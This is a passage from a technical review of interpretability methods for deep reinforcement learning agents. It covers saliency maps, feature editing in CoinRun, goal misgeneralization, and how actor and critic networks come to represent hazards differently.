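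The last two cases are closer to a policy ignoring a detected hazard, because the agent responds to the relevant part of the screen but doesn't escape. However, a saliency map that highlights Pac-Man doesn't show that the network has detected the ghost. By the last frame before a capture, it may also be too late to escape, as with the closed alcove.

### Testing the claims by changing the game

By 2019, explanations based on saliency maps had become common. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), Atrey, Clary and Jensen reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 of them used the maps as evidence for a total of 46 claims about agents. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned. Only three came with any further experimental evidence.

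Many of the untested claims concern enemies. One paper concluded that a Ms. Pac-Man agent surrounded by ghosts had detected all of them but had no escape route. Another claimed that a Freeway agent correctly ignores distant cars in favour of nearer, more dangerous ones. Wang and colleagues' account of Enduro is also untested. Each claim may be true, but the maps alone don't establish whether an escape route existed or whether the agent would have reacted to a nearer car.

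Atrey and colleagues propose changing the game itself instead of blurring pixels, because blurring creates images that the game would never produce, and the network's response to them may mean little. They used ToyBox, a version of several Atari games that lets an experimenter move objects, and drew new maps from the changed scene. Their agents used A2C, a close relative of A3C. If a Breakout agent has learned to aim at tunnels in the wall, its map should stay bright on the tunnel when the whole wall moves sideways. Instead, the map dimmed at the tunnel when the wall moved left and brightened there when the wall moved right. The response depended on where the tunnel was, so the agent had not learned a general rule about tunnels.

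They also changed the displayed score in Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player. Resetting it to zero at irregular intervals or replacing it with random numbers made the agent collect less reward, often because it died early. The score's brightness over time hardly changed, even though the agent behaved quite differently.

### Enemy distance in Amidar

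In Amidar, nearby enemies seemed brighter on the saliency maps than distant ones. This suggests that the agent has learned to identify nearby enemies and so avoids them. Atrey and colleagues recorded the distance and saliency of each of the game's five enemies over 1,000 frames of normal play. They then moved bright enemies closer to the player or farther away and measured the saliency again.

They did this with gradient maps, Greydanus's blur, and object saliency, which covers an object with the background colour. The table gives the correlation between distance and saliency for the last two. A negative number means nearer enemies were brighter.

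| Enemy | Object saliency, normal play | Object saliency, enemy moved | Blur, normal play | Blur, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

The correlation of −0.298 for the second enemy is probably a misprint. The paper reports a p-value of 0.35 for it, which fits a correlation of about −0.03 over 1,000 frames.

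Atrey and colleagues conclude that distance and saliency are uncorrelated, which is a little too strong for normal play. With the blur method, all five enemies were brighter when nearer, and each of these correlations is far too large to be due to chance, though distance accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in saliency. The main result came from moving the enemies. For object saliency, the correlations then shrank to almost nothing. With the blur method, only the first enemy kept a clear link in the expected direction, and it was weak. The gradient maps gave exactly zero for every enemy. The pattern in normal play probably came from something that varies with distance, such as the enemy's place in the maze.

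Amidar is deterministic, so an agent can score well by memorizing a safe route. Such an agent would have little need to respond to enemies until someone moved them. Memorization may also explain the result for one of the three tested claims in the survey. Researchers placed an extra dot next to a Ms. Pac-Man agent's usual path, and the agent stayed on the path without eating the dot.

The experiment tested only the link between distance and saliency. Atrey and colleagues did not report whether the agent moved away from enemies that they placed closer, which would have tested avoidance directly. They also gave one saliency score per enemy, so we can't tell whether the actor and critic responded differently. The results show that a bright enemy on a saliency map doesn't imply that the agent recognizes nearby danger, but they don't show what this agent's value network predicted.

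### Policy and value maps in Starpilot

Memorized routes are less useful in Procgen, a set of 16 games that generate their levels at random. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues, 2026) trained PPO agents on these games at several image sizes and computed separate gradient maps for the policy and value networks, which shared an encoder. In Starpilot, the agent flies a ship among small, fast enemies and projectiles.

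For each frame, Trumpp and colleagues scaled the gradients to run from 0 to 1 and marked every pixel above 0.1. The "sparsity" of a map is the fraction of pixels below that threshold. The value maps covered large parts of the scene at every resolution. The researchers expected this, because V is an assessment of the whole situation.

The policy maps depended on the type of encoder. With Impoola, which averages each feature over the image before passing it on, the marked area shrank from about 28 per cent of the image at 64 by 64 pixels to 18 per cent at 112 by 112, and concentrated on the agent's ship, nearby enemies and projectiles. With Impala, the more common encoder, which keeps every position separate, the policy maps stayed diffuse on new levels.

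Here the policy map singles out hazards better than the value map does, which is the opposite of the pattern in question. The result also shows that a bright enemy on a value map may mean little, because if much of the map is bright, many enemies will be bright along with the background behind them. It is more useful to compare the enemy with the rest of the same map.

An agent might also fail to react because blurring at the usual 64 by 64 pixels can obscure small objects. Starpilot was among the games where agents gained most from larger images. Trumpp and colleagues link this gain to the narrower policy maps, but they did not test the link by removing or moving enemies. Because they rescaled each frame separately, the sparsity figures describe the shape of the policy's response, not its strength.

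### Following saliency through training

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) respond to Atrey's criticism by adding up the saliency on each object, tracking the totals through training and pairing them with tests of behaviour. They mainly use layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides an output among the neurons of each earlier layer in turn, back to the pixels. They repeated the main Atari and Pong results with gradient and perturbation methods.

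Two of the Pong variants add a second ball. In the first, the extra ball gives no reward. The agents' saliency was highest on the ordinary ball, but some remained on the extra one. In the second, the agent gets a reward each time the extra ball bounces off its paddle, while the ordinary ball keeps the usual rewards for scoring and missing. Saliency then shifted to the extra ball.

Beylier and colleagues gave 20 agents of each kind 100 trials in which they could reach only one of the two balls. The agents mostly went for the ball with more saliency, and swapping the colours did not change this. Agents from the first variant still sometimes played the worthless ball, although the designers had not intended this. In the second variant, an agent loses reward by letting the ordinary ball past, but this may still be the better choice if rebounds earn more.

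A third case used simulated arms that had to press one of four coloured buttons. Agents trained with fixed buttons relied more on sensing their own joints and muscles than on vision. Agents trained with moving buttons had significantly more saliency on the buttons. The fixed-button agents had apparently memorised the positions, a strategy that would fail if the buttons moved.

In Breakout, two Q-learning algorithms ended with about 60 per cent of their saliency on the bricks, against about 20 per cent for A2C and PPO. As these totals predicted, changing the colour of the bricks ruined the Q-learning agents' scores and barely affected those of A2C and PPO. This is much stronger evidence than a saliency map alone, because the researchers changed the feature and measured what the agents did.

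The study also found that saliency on the ball and paddle in Breakout rose before scores improved noticeably. An agent may therefore respond to an object before it has learned what to do about it. But the saliency totals come from the last layer that the actor and critic share, so they can't show which of the two training signals produced the response.

### Bright on the value map, dark on the policy map

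None of these studies shows a hazard that lowers the value prediction but leaves the policy unchanged when avoiding it would have increased the return. A hazard that is bright in the value map and dark in the policy map would suggest such a case and be a good reason to investigate. But the car in Enduro produces the same pattern when it is too far away to matter for steering, and a hazard might too if the policy can infer its position from earlier frames.

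Better maps would not settle the matter, because in the corridor they would look almost the same whether the alcove is open or closed. If an agent dodges once in a hundred times whether or not a saw is present, its policy score is zero in both cases. If the perturbation erases the saw completely, V returns to 0. With the alcove open, V with the saw is −0.99 and the value score S_V is 0.49. With the alcove closed, V with the saw is −1 and S_V is 0.50.

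The maps are nearly identical, although only the agent beside the open alcove could earn more reward by dodging. To tell the two cases apart, an experimenter has to force the agent to dodge and then measure the return.

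## CoinRun: tracing hazards from the image to the value prediction

An experimenter can check what a saliency map suggests by changing the game. Another way is to remove whatever in the network responds to a hazard and count how often the agent then crashes. In 2020, a team of interpretability researchers did this with a PPO agent that played CoinRun, a game in which saws are hazards. They found the network's saw feature through the value prediction, then measured the feature's effect on behaviour.

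### The game and the network

CoinRun is a side-scrolling platform game. The agent runs and jumps past stationary buzzsaws, moving enemies and chasms with lava at the bottom to collect a coin at the end of the level. A program generates each level at random, so the agent can't rely on a memorized route.

The agent gets a fixed reward for reaching the coin and no other reward or penalty. An agent killed by a saw therefore loses only the coin's reward, as in the version of the corridor without a penalty. If that reward counts as 1, V is the chance of reaching the coin, multiplied by 0.999 for each remaining step. A prediction of 0.94 could mean that the agent is certain to reach the coin in about 60 steps, or that it is almost at the coin but has a 6 per cent chance of dying first.

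At each step, the agent receives a single image of 64 by 64 pixels. Two grey squares in the corner show its speed, but the network has no memory, so it retains no information about objects that have just gone out of view. The image passes through five convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, and then two dense layers, which combine information from the whole image. The last layer outputs the value and one logit for each of the game's nine actions. The actor and critic share everything before that layer, so the value and every logit are different weighted sums of the same 512 numbers. Training lasted about 2 billion steps.

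The team deliberately used five convolutional layers, fewer than the standard design it started from. With this change, the features that respond to objects were concentrated in the third layer, which the whole analysis uses.

### Integrated gradients at a hidden layer

Let a = A(x) be the activations of the third convolutional layer for image x, and let F be the rest of the network up to the value output, so that V(x) = F(A(x)). The team wanted to divide the value prediction among these activations. Multiplying each activation by the slope of F at that point is the simplest way, but as the previous section explained, a slope can be zero where a feature has already had its full effect. Integrated gradients instead average the slope while all the activations grow together from zero to their actual level:

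attribution of aᵢ = aᵢ · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂aᵢ(αa) dα

The attributions add up to a known total. By the chain rule, the rate at which F(αa) changes as α increases is the sum of aᵢ · ∂F/∂aᵢ(αa) over all the activations. Integrating that rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives the total change in F, so

sum of attributions = F(a) − F(0) = V(x) − F(0)

F(0) is the prediction with every activation in the layer set to zero. The team found that F(0) was of the same order of magnitude as the average prediction, which makes it a reasonable starting point. The program evaluates the slope at only ten values of α, so the sum is approximate.

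Suppose V falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.5 as a single saw activation rises from 0 to 1, and doesn't change above 1. If the activation is 2, the slope there is zero, so the simple method attributes none of the fall in V to the saw. The integrated gradient method averages the slope along the path from 0 to 2, which is −0.4 over the first half and zero over the second. The average is −0.2, and multiplying it by the activation of 2 gives −0.4, the full fall in V.

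A feature's attribution can still differ from the effect of removing it. If a saw feature and a gap feature lower V only when both are active, by 0.4 times the product of their activations, and both activations are 1, each feature gets an attribution of −0.2. But removing either one would raise V by the full 0.4.

### Finding the saw feature by matrix factorization

The third convolutional layer has 32 channels at every position in the image, too many to inspect frame by frame. The team collected a few thousand observations from play, computed the value attributions, and arranged them in a table with a row for each position in each observation and a column for each channel. They planned to simplify the table with non-negative matrix factorization, which requires entries that aren't negative, so they put the positive and negative parts of the attributions in separate rows. The factorization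 approximates the table as the product of two much smaller tables, also with no negative entries. One lists a few recurring combinations of channels, and the other gives the strength of each combination at each position.

For one illustrated frame, the team reduced the layer to four combinations of channels, each drawn mostly from a single channel. The team looked at the image patches that activated each combination most strongly and labelled the four buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or an enemy moving right. Such patches can be misleading. For another feature, the strongest examples all contained buzzsaws, but the feature often responded to platforms with no saws.

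Factorizing attributions instead of activations selects features that contribute to the value output, so it could miss a feature that only the policy uses. Finding a saw feature this way also doesn't show whether the policy uses it.

The sign of an attribution can also be misleading. Coins usually had positive attributions and enemies negative ones, but in one frame the saw feature had a positive attribution at one position and a negative one right next to it. The team's best guess is that correlated features cause this. For example, coins and long walls both appear at the end of a level. If V should rise by 2 points there, the network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both give the same prediction, but the second gives a harmless wall a negative attribution. A negative attribution at an object's position is therefore weak evidence that the object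 is dangerous.

### Three failures

The trained agent failed about one level in 200. The team stepped through some of these failures frame by frame and published three hand-picked examples.

In the first, a moving enemy hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent drifted too far to the right and could not avoid the saw by the time it reappeared. An agent with memory might have allowed for the hidden saw, but this one had no memory. Its policy and value network both depend on the same image, so neither had information about the saw while the agent could still steer away.

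The second involved the controls. Pressing down immediately after up cancels a jump, but pressing down on top of a box makes the agent step off it. The agent pressed down in a way that would have delayed a jump, and stepped down onto an enemy instead. Of the three, this is the closest to an agent ignoring a hazard. However, the team explains it as an action whose effect didn't suit the situation, and doesn't show that V had fallen beforehand while a safer action stayed improbable.

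In the third, the agent jumped towards a platform that then moved below the edge of the image. The agent didn't travel far enough to the right and missed the landing.

None of these examples is a clear case of a visible, avoidable hazard lowering V without changing the policy. The team adds that unlucky sampling often contributed to failures, since a policy that gives a fatal action a 1 per cent chance will occasionally take it. Three chosen examples also can't show how common each cause was.

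### A false buzzsaw

To look for errors in the value prediction, the team computed generalized advantage estimates along recorded play and examined the steps where they were unusually high or low. At one step, V rose from 95 to 98 per cent because the network misidentified a curved, yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, as a coin. At another, V fell from 94 to 85 per cent for a single step, largely because the saw feature responded to the agent's grey-blue figure crouching against a mottled background. The image also contained a real saw, but it contributed less to the drop.

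According to the team, these errors were too brief to affect the agent's behaviour. In the second, the value prediction drops by nine points and the agent carries on, which from the outside looks exactly like a policy ignoring a hazard that the value network detects. But there was no saw where the feature responded, so carrying on was correct. An unchanged action also doesn't show that the action probabilities stayed the same.

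V's recovery one step later limits the effect of such an error on training. Suppose V goes from 0.94 to 0.85 and back to 0.94, with no reward in between and no later errors. With the team's settings of γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.95, the prediction error is about −0.091 for the action before the false saw and +0.089 for the action taken while it is there. In the earlier action's advantage estimate, the recovery cancels nearly all of the drop, leaving −0.006. The later action's estimate is +0.089, so an update would slightly reinforce that action, whatever it was. If V recovers after every possible action, this effect averages out to zero over many such frames.

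It is less certain that the network detected a saw that wasn't there than that V fell. The team warns that attributions behave especially strangely when the network's outputs are extreme, and in this frame most features had both substantial positive and substantial negative attributions. A direct test would be to change the colour of the agent's figure and check whether V returned to 94 per cent.

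### Removing the saw feature

The strongest evidence about the policy comes from editing the network. Let v be the combination of channels that makes up the saw feature. The team built the matrix

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

which removes the part of any activation vector that lies along v and keeps the rest. It then multiplied the weights of the next convolutional layer by P, so that this layer no longer received the saw feature. Because the feature came almost entirely from one channel, the edit was close to disconnecting that channel. The team made a second edited network in the same way for enemies moving left.

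Each network then played 10,000 levels. The team also tested the original network in a version of the game with invisible saws. The table gives the percentage of levels that each agent failed, by the object it hit.

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Saw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
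| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, saws invisible | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the saw feature raised the number of levels lost to saws from 37 to 1,276, while the number lost to left-moving enemies stayed at 16. General damage to the network would have raised both numbers. Removing the feature for left-moving enemies also increased collisions with right-moving enemies, but enemies in CoinRun can change direction, so some of them may have been moving left when the agent had to react.

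This is evidence against a gap between the value prediction and the policy in this network. The team had found the saw feature through its effect on V, which is not used to choose actions, and edited a trained agent without training it further. The extra collisions must therefore have come from changes in the policy's outputs, so the policy had been using the saw feature to avoid saws.

The edit only partly removed the network's ability to detect saws. It raised the failure rate by 12.4 percentage points, about 39 per cent of the 31.8-point increase caused by making the saws invisible. Repeating the procedure raised that share to around 50 per cent at most before other abilities suffered. The network must have had other ways of detecting saws, and the experiment doesn't show whether the value and policy outputs relied on them equally.

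The result is also an average over many levels, and the agent is very capable. It loses only 0.37 per cent of levels to saws, so it can't be ignoring many avoidable ones, though in some of those 37 levels the actor could still have ignored a saw that the critic detected. Because the actor and critic share nearly all their layers, the result is weak evidence about networks with separate encoders.

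Researchers could use the same edit to create the missing case. They could let the edited network choose the actions and train a separate, unedited value network on the resulting episodes. That value network should learn to predict a low return at saws that the edited agent tends to run into, including those it could have jumped over. Researchers could then try their diagnostic tests on an agent with a known fault.

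### Varied levels and readable features

The method finds more interpretable features in agents trained on more levels. The team trained further agents on fixed sets of levels, and two researchers judged whether each agent's features made sense. Agents trained on 100 levels completed more than 99.9 per cent of those levels but only 62 to 64 per cent of new ones, and the researchers judged about 20 per cent of the agents' features interpretable on average. Agents trained on 100,000 levels completed 99 per cent of new levels, and the average rose to about 84 per cent.

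In one agent trained on 100 levels, V rose smoothly as the level went on and the features picked out irrelevant background objects, which suggests that the agent had memorized how many steps remained. Such an agent might not respond to a saw in either its policy or V. The team proposed that interpretable features arise only when training is varied enough, but called the idea highly unproven. The researchers judged interpretability subjectively, and they could sometimes guess the number of training levels from the value graphs.

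More recently, in *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Pandev (2025) computed saliency maps for five kinds of CoinRun agent, each trained for one million steps on ten levels. The curiosity-driven agent's maps became concentrated on platform edges and collectible objects during training. With so few levels, memorization is a serious alternative explanation, and Pandev didn't test the maps by removing any object or feature.

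### Later edits to trained agents

Nobody appears to have published a direct repeat of the saw edit on another CoinRun agent. *Saliency as causality*, an unfinished draft about a CoinRun agent with a recurrent memory, is the closest. It reports that both the saw in the image and a saw direction in the agent's memory contributed to one jump over a buzzsaw. The draft attributes the action directly, while the 2020 experiment studied the action's causes only through the edit.

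The draft then describes a test in which the program replaced any movement of the agent's memory in the saw direction with movement in the direction that represents boxes, which are safe to land on. The agent reportedly jumped onto saws much more often. This would show that the policy uses the difference between saws and boxes, but the draft gives no failure rates, so the result is much weaker evidence than the 10,000-level tests.

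A study of another game suggests that removing one feature won't always be possible. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, based on a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, studies an agent with a similar network of five convolutional layers. The agent plays Heist, a maze game in which it collects up to three coloured keys to reach a gem. The same channels in the network responded to all of these objects, at different strengths. Sparse autoencoders, which try to split mixed activations into separate features, showed the same pattern.

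If a network represented saws and boxes like this, deleting the shared channel would affect both, and the precise result in the CoinRun table would be hard to reproduce. The Heist researchers could still control the agent by location. In every trial where they set the activations for some arms of a maze to zero, the agent went to an arm they had left alone. Heist has no hazards, so the study doesn't test avoidance.

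The Heist study also shows how much a probe's result depends on the layer. A probe identified the agent's current target with 99.3 per cent accuracy from the fourth convolutional layer, but did no better than chance from the last fully connected layer. The target plainly affected the agent's movements, so a failed probe near the output doesn't prove that the policy ignored the information.

Other researchers have developed more systematic ways to find the parts of an agent worth editing. Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, trained policy networks with sparse, local connections and found separate modules for moving along different axes of a grid. They checked this by changing the weights. Sobotka (2025), in *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, isolated small memory circuits in an agent and used them to change its behaviour, succeeding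 90 per cent of the time on average.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2026) traced how obstacles affect the moves chosen by a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes to marked squares. Some of the network's channels store the directions in which the agent will later push each box. They found that obstacles put negative values into these channels, which spread backwards along the planned path and erase its last few steps so that a different route can form.

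## An actor and a critic that learn different things

In the CoinRun experiment with the edited network, the policy relied on the same saw feature that the researchers had found through the value prediction. But the policy and the value prediction can also come to depend on different things, even when they share an encoder. The clearest behavioural example is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), where Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained another PPO agent on CoinRun and then changed the levels. Their example concerns a goal rather than a hazard, and it arises under distribution shift, which means that the situations in use differ from those in training.

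### The coin beside the wall

The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels. Touching the coin gave a reward of 10 and ended the episode. The coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. After training, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still navigated competently to the end of the level but generally ignored the coin.

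Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but appears to pursue something other than the reward it received in training. An agent that dies or gets stuck in the new setting has a capability failure instead.

The formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's path. One is that the agent pursues some reward function, and the other is that it follows a fixed rule from observations to actions, with no goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little reward but its path is more probable under the goal-based explanation. In a small grid world, an agent that walked reliably to the goal's old position had a negative log-probability of 14.1 under the goal-based explanation and 30 under the fixed-rule one, where lower means more probable. For an agent that had memorized one route and moved at random when it started elsewhere, the numbers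 were 72 and 69, which favours the fixed rule. This calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so the evidence from CoinRun is the agent's observed behaviour.

The training levels rewarded "reach the coin" and "go right" equally, so training did not favour the first over the second. When just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents missed the coin much less often in the test levels.

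The same thing happened in other games. An agent that had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. In another maze, only opening chests gave a reward, and each chest required a key. An agent that had trained with few keys and many chests collected every key before opening the last chest, even when it needed only half of them.

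### Running through the wall

Langosco and colleagues then asked whether the critic had learned the same substitute for the coin as the actor. They compared its value predictions on 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The critic predicted much higher values at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

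The policy may have kept a slight response to the coin. Agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed randomly placed coins somewhat less often than a policy that could not detect coins would have.

The researchers made the end wall permeable to distinguish between an agent that had learned to go to the wall and one that had learned to go right. In a typical episode, the value prediction peaked around step 35, when the agent was just to the left of the wall. The agent kept moving right and passed through. It did so in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, although the published value curve covers only one of them.

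A PPO agent doesn't use the critic's value prediction to choose its actions, so a fall in V cannot make it turn back. Langosco and colleagues are therefore wrong to conclude that an actor consistent with this critic would have stayed at the wall, or returned to it after passing through.

The training levels also gave the actor no reason to stop. V rises towards the wall because the coin's reward is getting closer, and touching the coin ended the episode, so the agent never experienced passing the wall and then earning less. V predicts reward but doesn't provide it. If the coin is elsewhere, an agent that stands at the wall for the rest of the episode earns nothing, however high V is.

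Suppose V is 9.9 beside the wall and 6 just beyond it, and training continues with the permeable wall and no coin there. With γ = 0.999, the prediction error for passing through is 0.999·6 − 9.9, or about −3.9, so the first updates would make the agent less likely to pass through. But the critic would also learn that waiting at the wall brings no reward, and its prediction there would fall. Training makes the two networks consistent only through the situations the agent visits.

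The experiment shows that the two outputs had learned to depend on different cues. The policy kept moving right with or without a solid wall, while the value prediction was highest beside the wall. Langosco and colleagues point out that such a difference could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true value function.

### The same mistake with a saw

A hazard could produce the same split. Suppose that every saw in the training corridors came with a flashing lamp, and that the alcove was always open. The policy could learn to dodge when the lamp flashes, while the critic learns to lower its prediction when a saw is in view. Both would work in training. In a corridor with a saw but no lamp, the critic's prediction would fall, but the agent would walk into the saw even though it has learned how to dodge.

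This failure differs from the one in the worked example, where the agent had hardly ever tried dodging. Here, a lamp without a saw would make the agent step into the alcove for no reason, while V would hardly change. The lamp case is hypothetical, because Langosco and colleagues tested only goals. Their result with the coin placed at random in 2 per cent of training levels suggests that including some saws without lamps in training could be a remedy.

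### An assembly line

The permeable wall shows that an actor and a critic can diverge. One reason they might is that they need different information. Garcin and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. It gets a higher reward for a correct decision than for a mistake. The episode ends when the agent accepts a defective part or has inspected every part. Levels differ in the specifications, number and order of the parts.

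The actor needs only two features, one for "accept this part" and one for "reject it". It doesn't need to encode the number of parts left or which level it is in.

The critic needs different information from the actor. Suppose a correct decision earns 1, a mistake earns 0 and there is no discounting. With three parts left, an agent that never makes mistakes has V = 3 whether the next part is good or defective. Its critic therefore needs only the number of remaining parts and no information about defects.

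An actor that received only the countdown could not inspect the parts. Garcin and colleagues say its best response would be to reject every part, to avoid ending the episode early. But the best response depends on the defect rate and the number of parts left. With ten parts left and a 1 per cent defect rate, accepting everything earns about 9.5 on average and rejecting everything earns 0.1. Both fall short of the 10 that an actor could earn by inspecting each part correctly.

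A defective part is a hazard in this example, and the perfect agent's policy responds to it while its value prediction doesn't. The reverse is true of a bad agent that accepts every part. If 10 per cent of parts are defective and three parts are left, V is 2.71 when the next part is good and 0 when it is defective. The critic therefore has to encode defects to predict the return, although the policy ignores them. Rejecting the defective part would earn 2.71, so the loss comes from the policy. Once the policy has learned to reject defective parts, the critic no longer needs to encode them.

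### What separate encoders learn

Garcin and colleagues tested whether real networks specialize in this way by training agents on the Procgen games, some with a shared encoder and some with separate encoders. They measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The table shows how the information in PPO's features differed when the encoders were separate rather than shared.

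| Information in the features | Actor's encoder | Critic's encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The return that follows | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two steps | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two observations come from consecutive steps | −96% | +324% |

Most of this fits the assembly line. A countdown helps identify the level, and its next value is predictable from the current one. The sequence of "accept" and "reject" features identifies the agent's actions but is of little use for predicting what comes next.

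Information about which level it is in can harm the actor. An inspector might learn that three objects on the line mean level 1, and that it should reject the triangle in level 1. This rule is useless in a new level. Garcin and colleagues prove an upper limit on the gap between the return on training levels and the return on all levels. The limit is proportional to the square root of the level information in the actor's features, so reducing that information by 20 per cent lowers the limit by about 11 per cent.

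In the second row, the actor's figure rose by 37 per cent with separate encoders, when it should have fallen if separation left the actor without value information. It is therefore too simple to explain a policy that ignores a hazard by saying that the critic has the value information and the actor lacks it. The measure covers everything that predicts the return, such as progress through a level, so it doesn't show whether either encoder represents hazards.

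The runs also differed in the number of training passes over each batch of data. The shared network was trained for three passes, the separate actor for one and the separate critic for nine. This may explain some of the differences in the table. Network size is a less likely explanation for the better scores of the separate networks, since they also outperformed a shared network with four times as many parameters.

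The results also don't directly explain the permeable wall, because that agent's actor and critic shared an encoder. The difference between them had to arise in the layers after it.

### Does value information help the actor?

The 37 per cent increase is relevant to an earlier disagreement. Garcin and colleagues cite two 2021 studies in which Cobbe and colleagues, and Raileanu and Fergus, found that separate networks learned faster and did better on new levels. They explained that the two training signals no longer interfered with each other, and that the critic could reuse data more often than the actor without overfitting.

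Cobbe and colleagues reported that training the actor's encoder to predict values improved performance. But Raileanu and Fergus found that PPO agents with a shared encoder tended to generalize better when their value predictions were worse, which suggests that value information hurts the actor.

Garcin and colleagues attribute the conflict to the data. Cobbe's algorithm, phasic policy gradient (PPG), alternates between ordinary policy updates and a separate phase that trains the actor's encoder to predict values. In Garcin's experiments, this phase came after every 32 rounds of policy updates and used the data from all of them. A penalty kept the phase from changing the action probabilities much.

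When the researchers varied the amount of data in this phase, performance and the actor's value information rose only with large, varied batches. The rise in level information came mainly from the additional updates. The researchers think varied data encourages the encoder to learn what predicts reward in every level, while a small batch lets it learn facts about particular levels.

Another experiment fits this explanation. Garcin and colleagues added an objective called MICo, which arranges features by differences in state value, to the actor of a PPO agent with separate encoders. The share of available level information held in the actor's features then rose from 52 per cent to about 85 per cent. Across the algorithms in the study, adding MICo to the actor generally lowered performance. Their broader conclusion, which they still present as a hypothesis, is that the actor benefits from information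 that holds across levels, whatever that information is about.

A saw ahead lowers the return in every corridor level, but only some levels have a long route to the exit. Training the actor's encoder to predict values could therefore give the actor a feature that detects saws, if the corridors varied enough.

### How the critic changes the data

The separate actor's value information increased even though nothing trained that actor to predict values. Its only link to the critic was the advantage estimates. Garcin and colleagues considered two explanations. Training on the advantages might make the actor's encoder extract more value information from each image, or it might change the policy so that the agent visits situations whose images contain more of that information.

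The shared encoder captured 89.3 per cent of the value information available in the observations, and the separate actor's encoder captured 90.1 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. With a separate actor, the agent collected different data, and those observations contained more value information, but the encoder had not become better at extracting it.

This is consistent with the earlier proof that a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged. When λ is below 1, the critic's errors still bias the advantage estimates and therefore the policy, which determines the states the agent visits next.

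The effect on the data was usually harmful. Adding MICo to the critic improved its value predictions but lowered the agent's performance. Training the actor to predict advantages had no noticeable effect by itself, but combining the two changes produced a sharp improvement. Garcin and colleagues suggest that some training objectives for the actor cancel the bias the critic introduces.

The critic can therefore be part of the reason an agent ignores a hazard, even if the critic's current prediction is correct. Its earlier errors may have steered the agent away from situations where it would have learned to dodge. Testing the finished networks would not reveal this, because the evidence is in the training data.

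### Hazards that only the critic can detect

In the cases so far, the actor and critic received the same observations. In an asymmetric actor-critic, only the critic gets extra information during training, such as the position of an opponent's hidden units in a strategy game. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) lists the magnetic control of plasma in a fusion device among the method's successful applications.

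Let h be the agent's history, meaning everything it has observed and done so far, and let i be the critic's extra information. The value is then

V(h,i) = Σ π(a|h) Q(h,i,a)

where the sum runs over all actions. The action values depend on i, but the policy π does not, so a hazard that appears only in i can change V but not the action probabilities.

Suppose there is a saw round a bend in the corridor 5 per cent of the time, and the agent's camera cannot show it. Walking on returns −1 if the saw is there and 0 if it isn't. Stepping into an alcove returns −0.1 either way because of the lost time. Walking on returns −0.05 on average, which is better than −0.1, so an agent without access to the saw's position should walk on.

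If the agent almost always does so, a critic that receives the saw's position predicts about −1 when the saw is there and about 0 when it isn't. The advantage of stepping aside is then 0.9 with the saw and −0.1 without it. The actor has the same input in both cases, so its updates average the two:

0.05·0.9 + 0.95·(−0.1) = −0.05

The average is negative, so training correctly makes stepping aside rarer. If the saw were there 20 per cent of the time, the average would be +0.1 and the agent would learn to step aside every time. Its behaviour would not depend on whether the saw was there in either case.

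This example complicates the test of forcing the agent to dodge. Forcing a dodge each time V falls raises the return by 0.9, but this doesn't show that the policy is faulty, because the experimenter used the critic's information to decide when to dodge. A fair test would force a dodge every time the agent's own observations match those it had when V fell, and this would lower the average return.

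Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025) prove in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* that a critic can use any extra signal i that depends on the state of the environment without changing the expected policy gradient. Given the agent's history h, the average of Q(h,i,a) over the possible values of i is Q(h,a), the value an ordinary critic estimates for action a. The proof requires the critic to receive h as well as i.

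An early version from 2018 gave the critic only the true state. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) notes that this biases the estimate of the value that the policy gradient needs. The policy acts on its history, so two agents in the same state may behave differently. For example, an agent that heard the saw earlier may be about to dodge, while one that heard nothing walks on.

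### Why designers accept the mismatch

If access to the true state doesn't change the expected gradient, its benefit must come from better value estimates. Lambrechts and colleagues compare upper bounds on the critic's error with and without that access. Both bounds include errors from limited training, from the simple form of the value function and from differences between the states the critic samples and those it uses for its targets. The critic without access also has an error from aliasing, which the critic with access avoids. Aliasing occurs when the agent's memory is the same after histories that imply different things about the true state.

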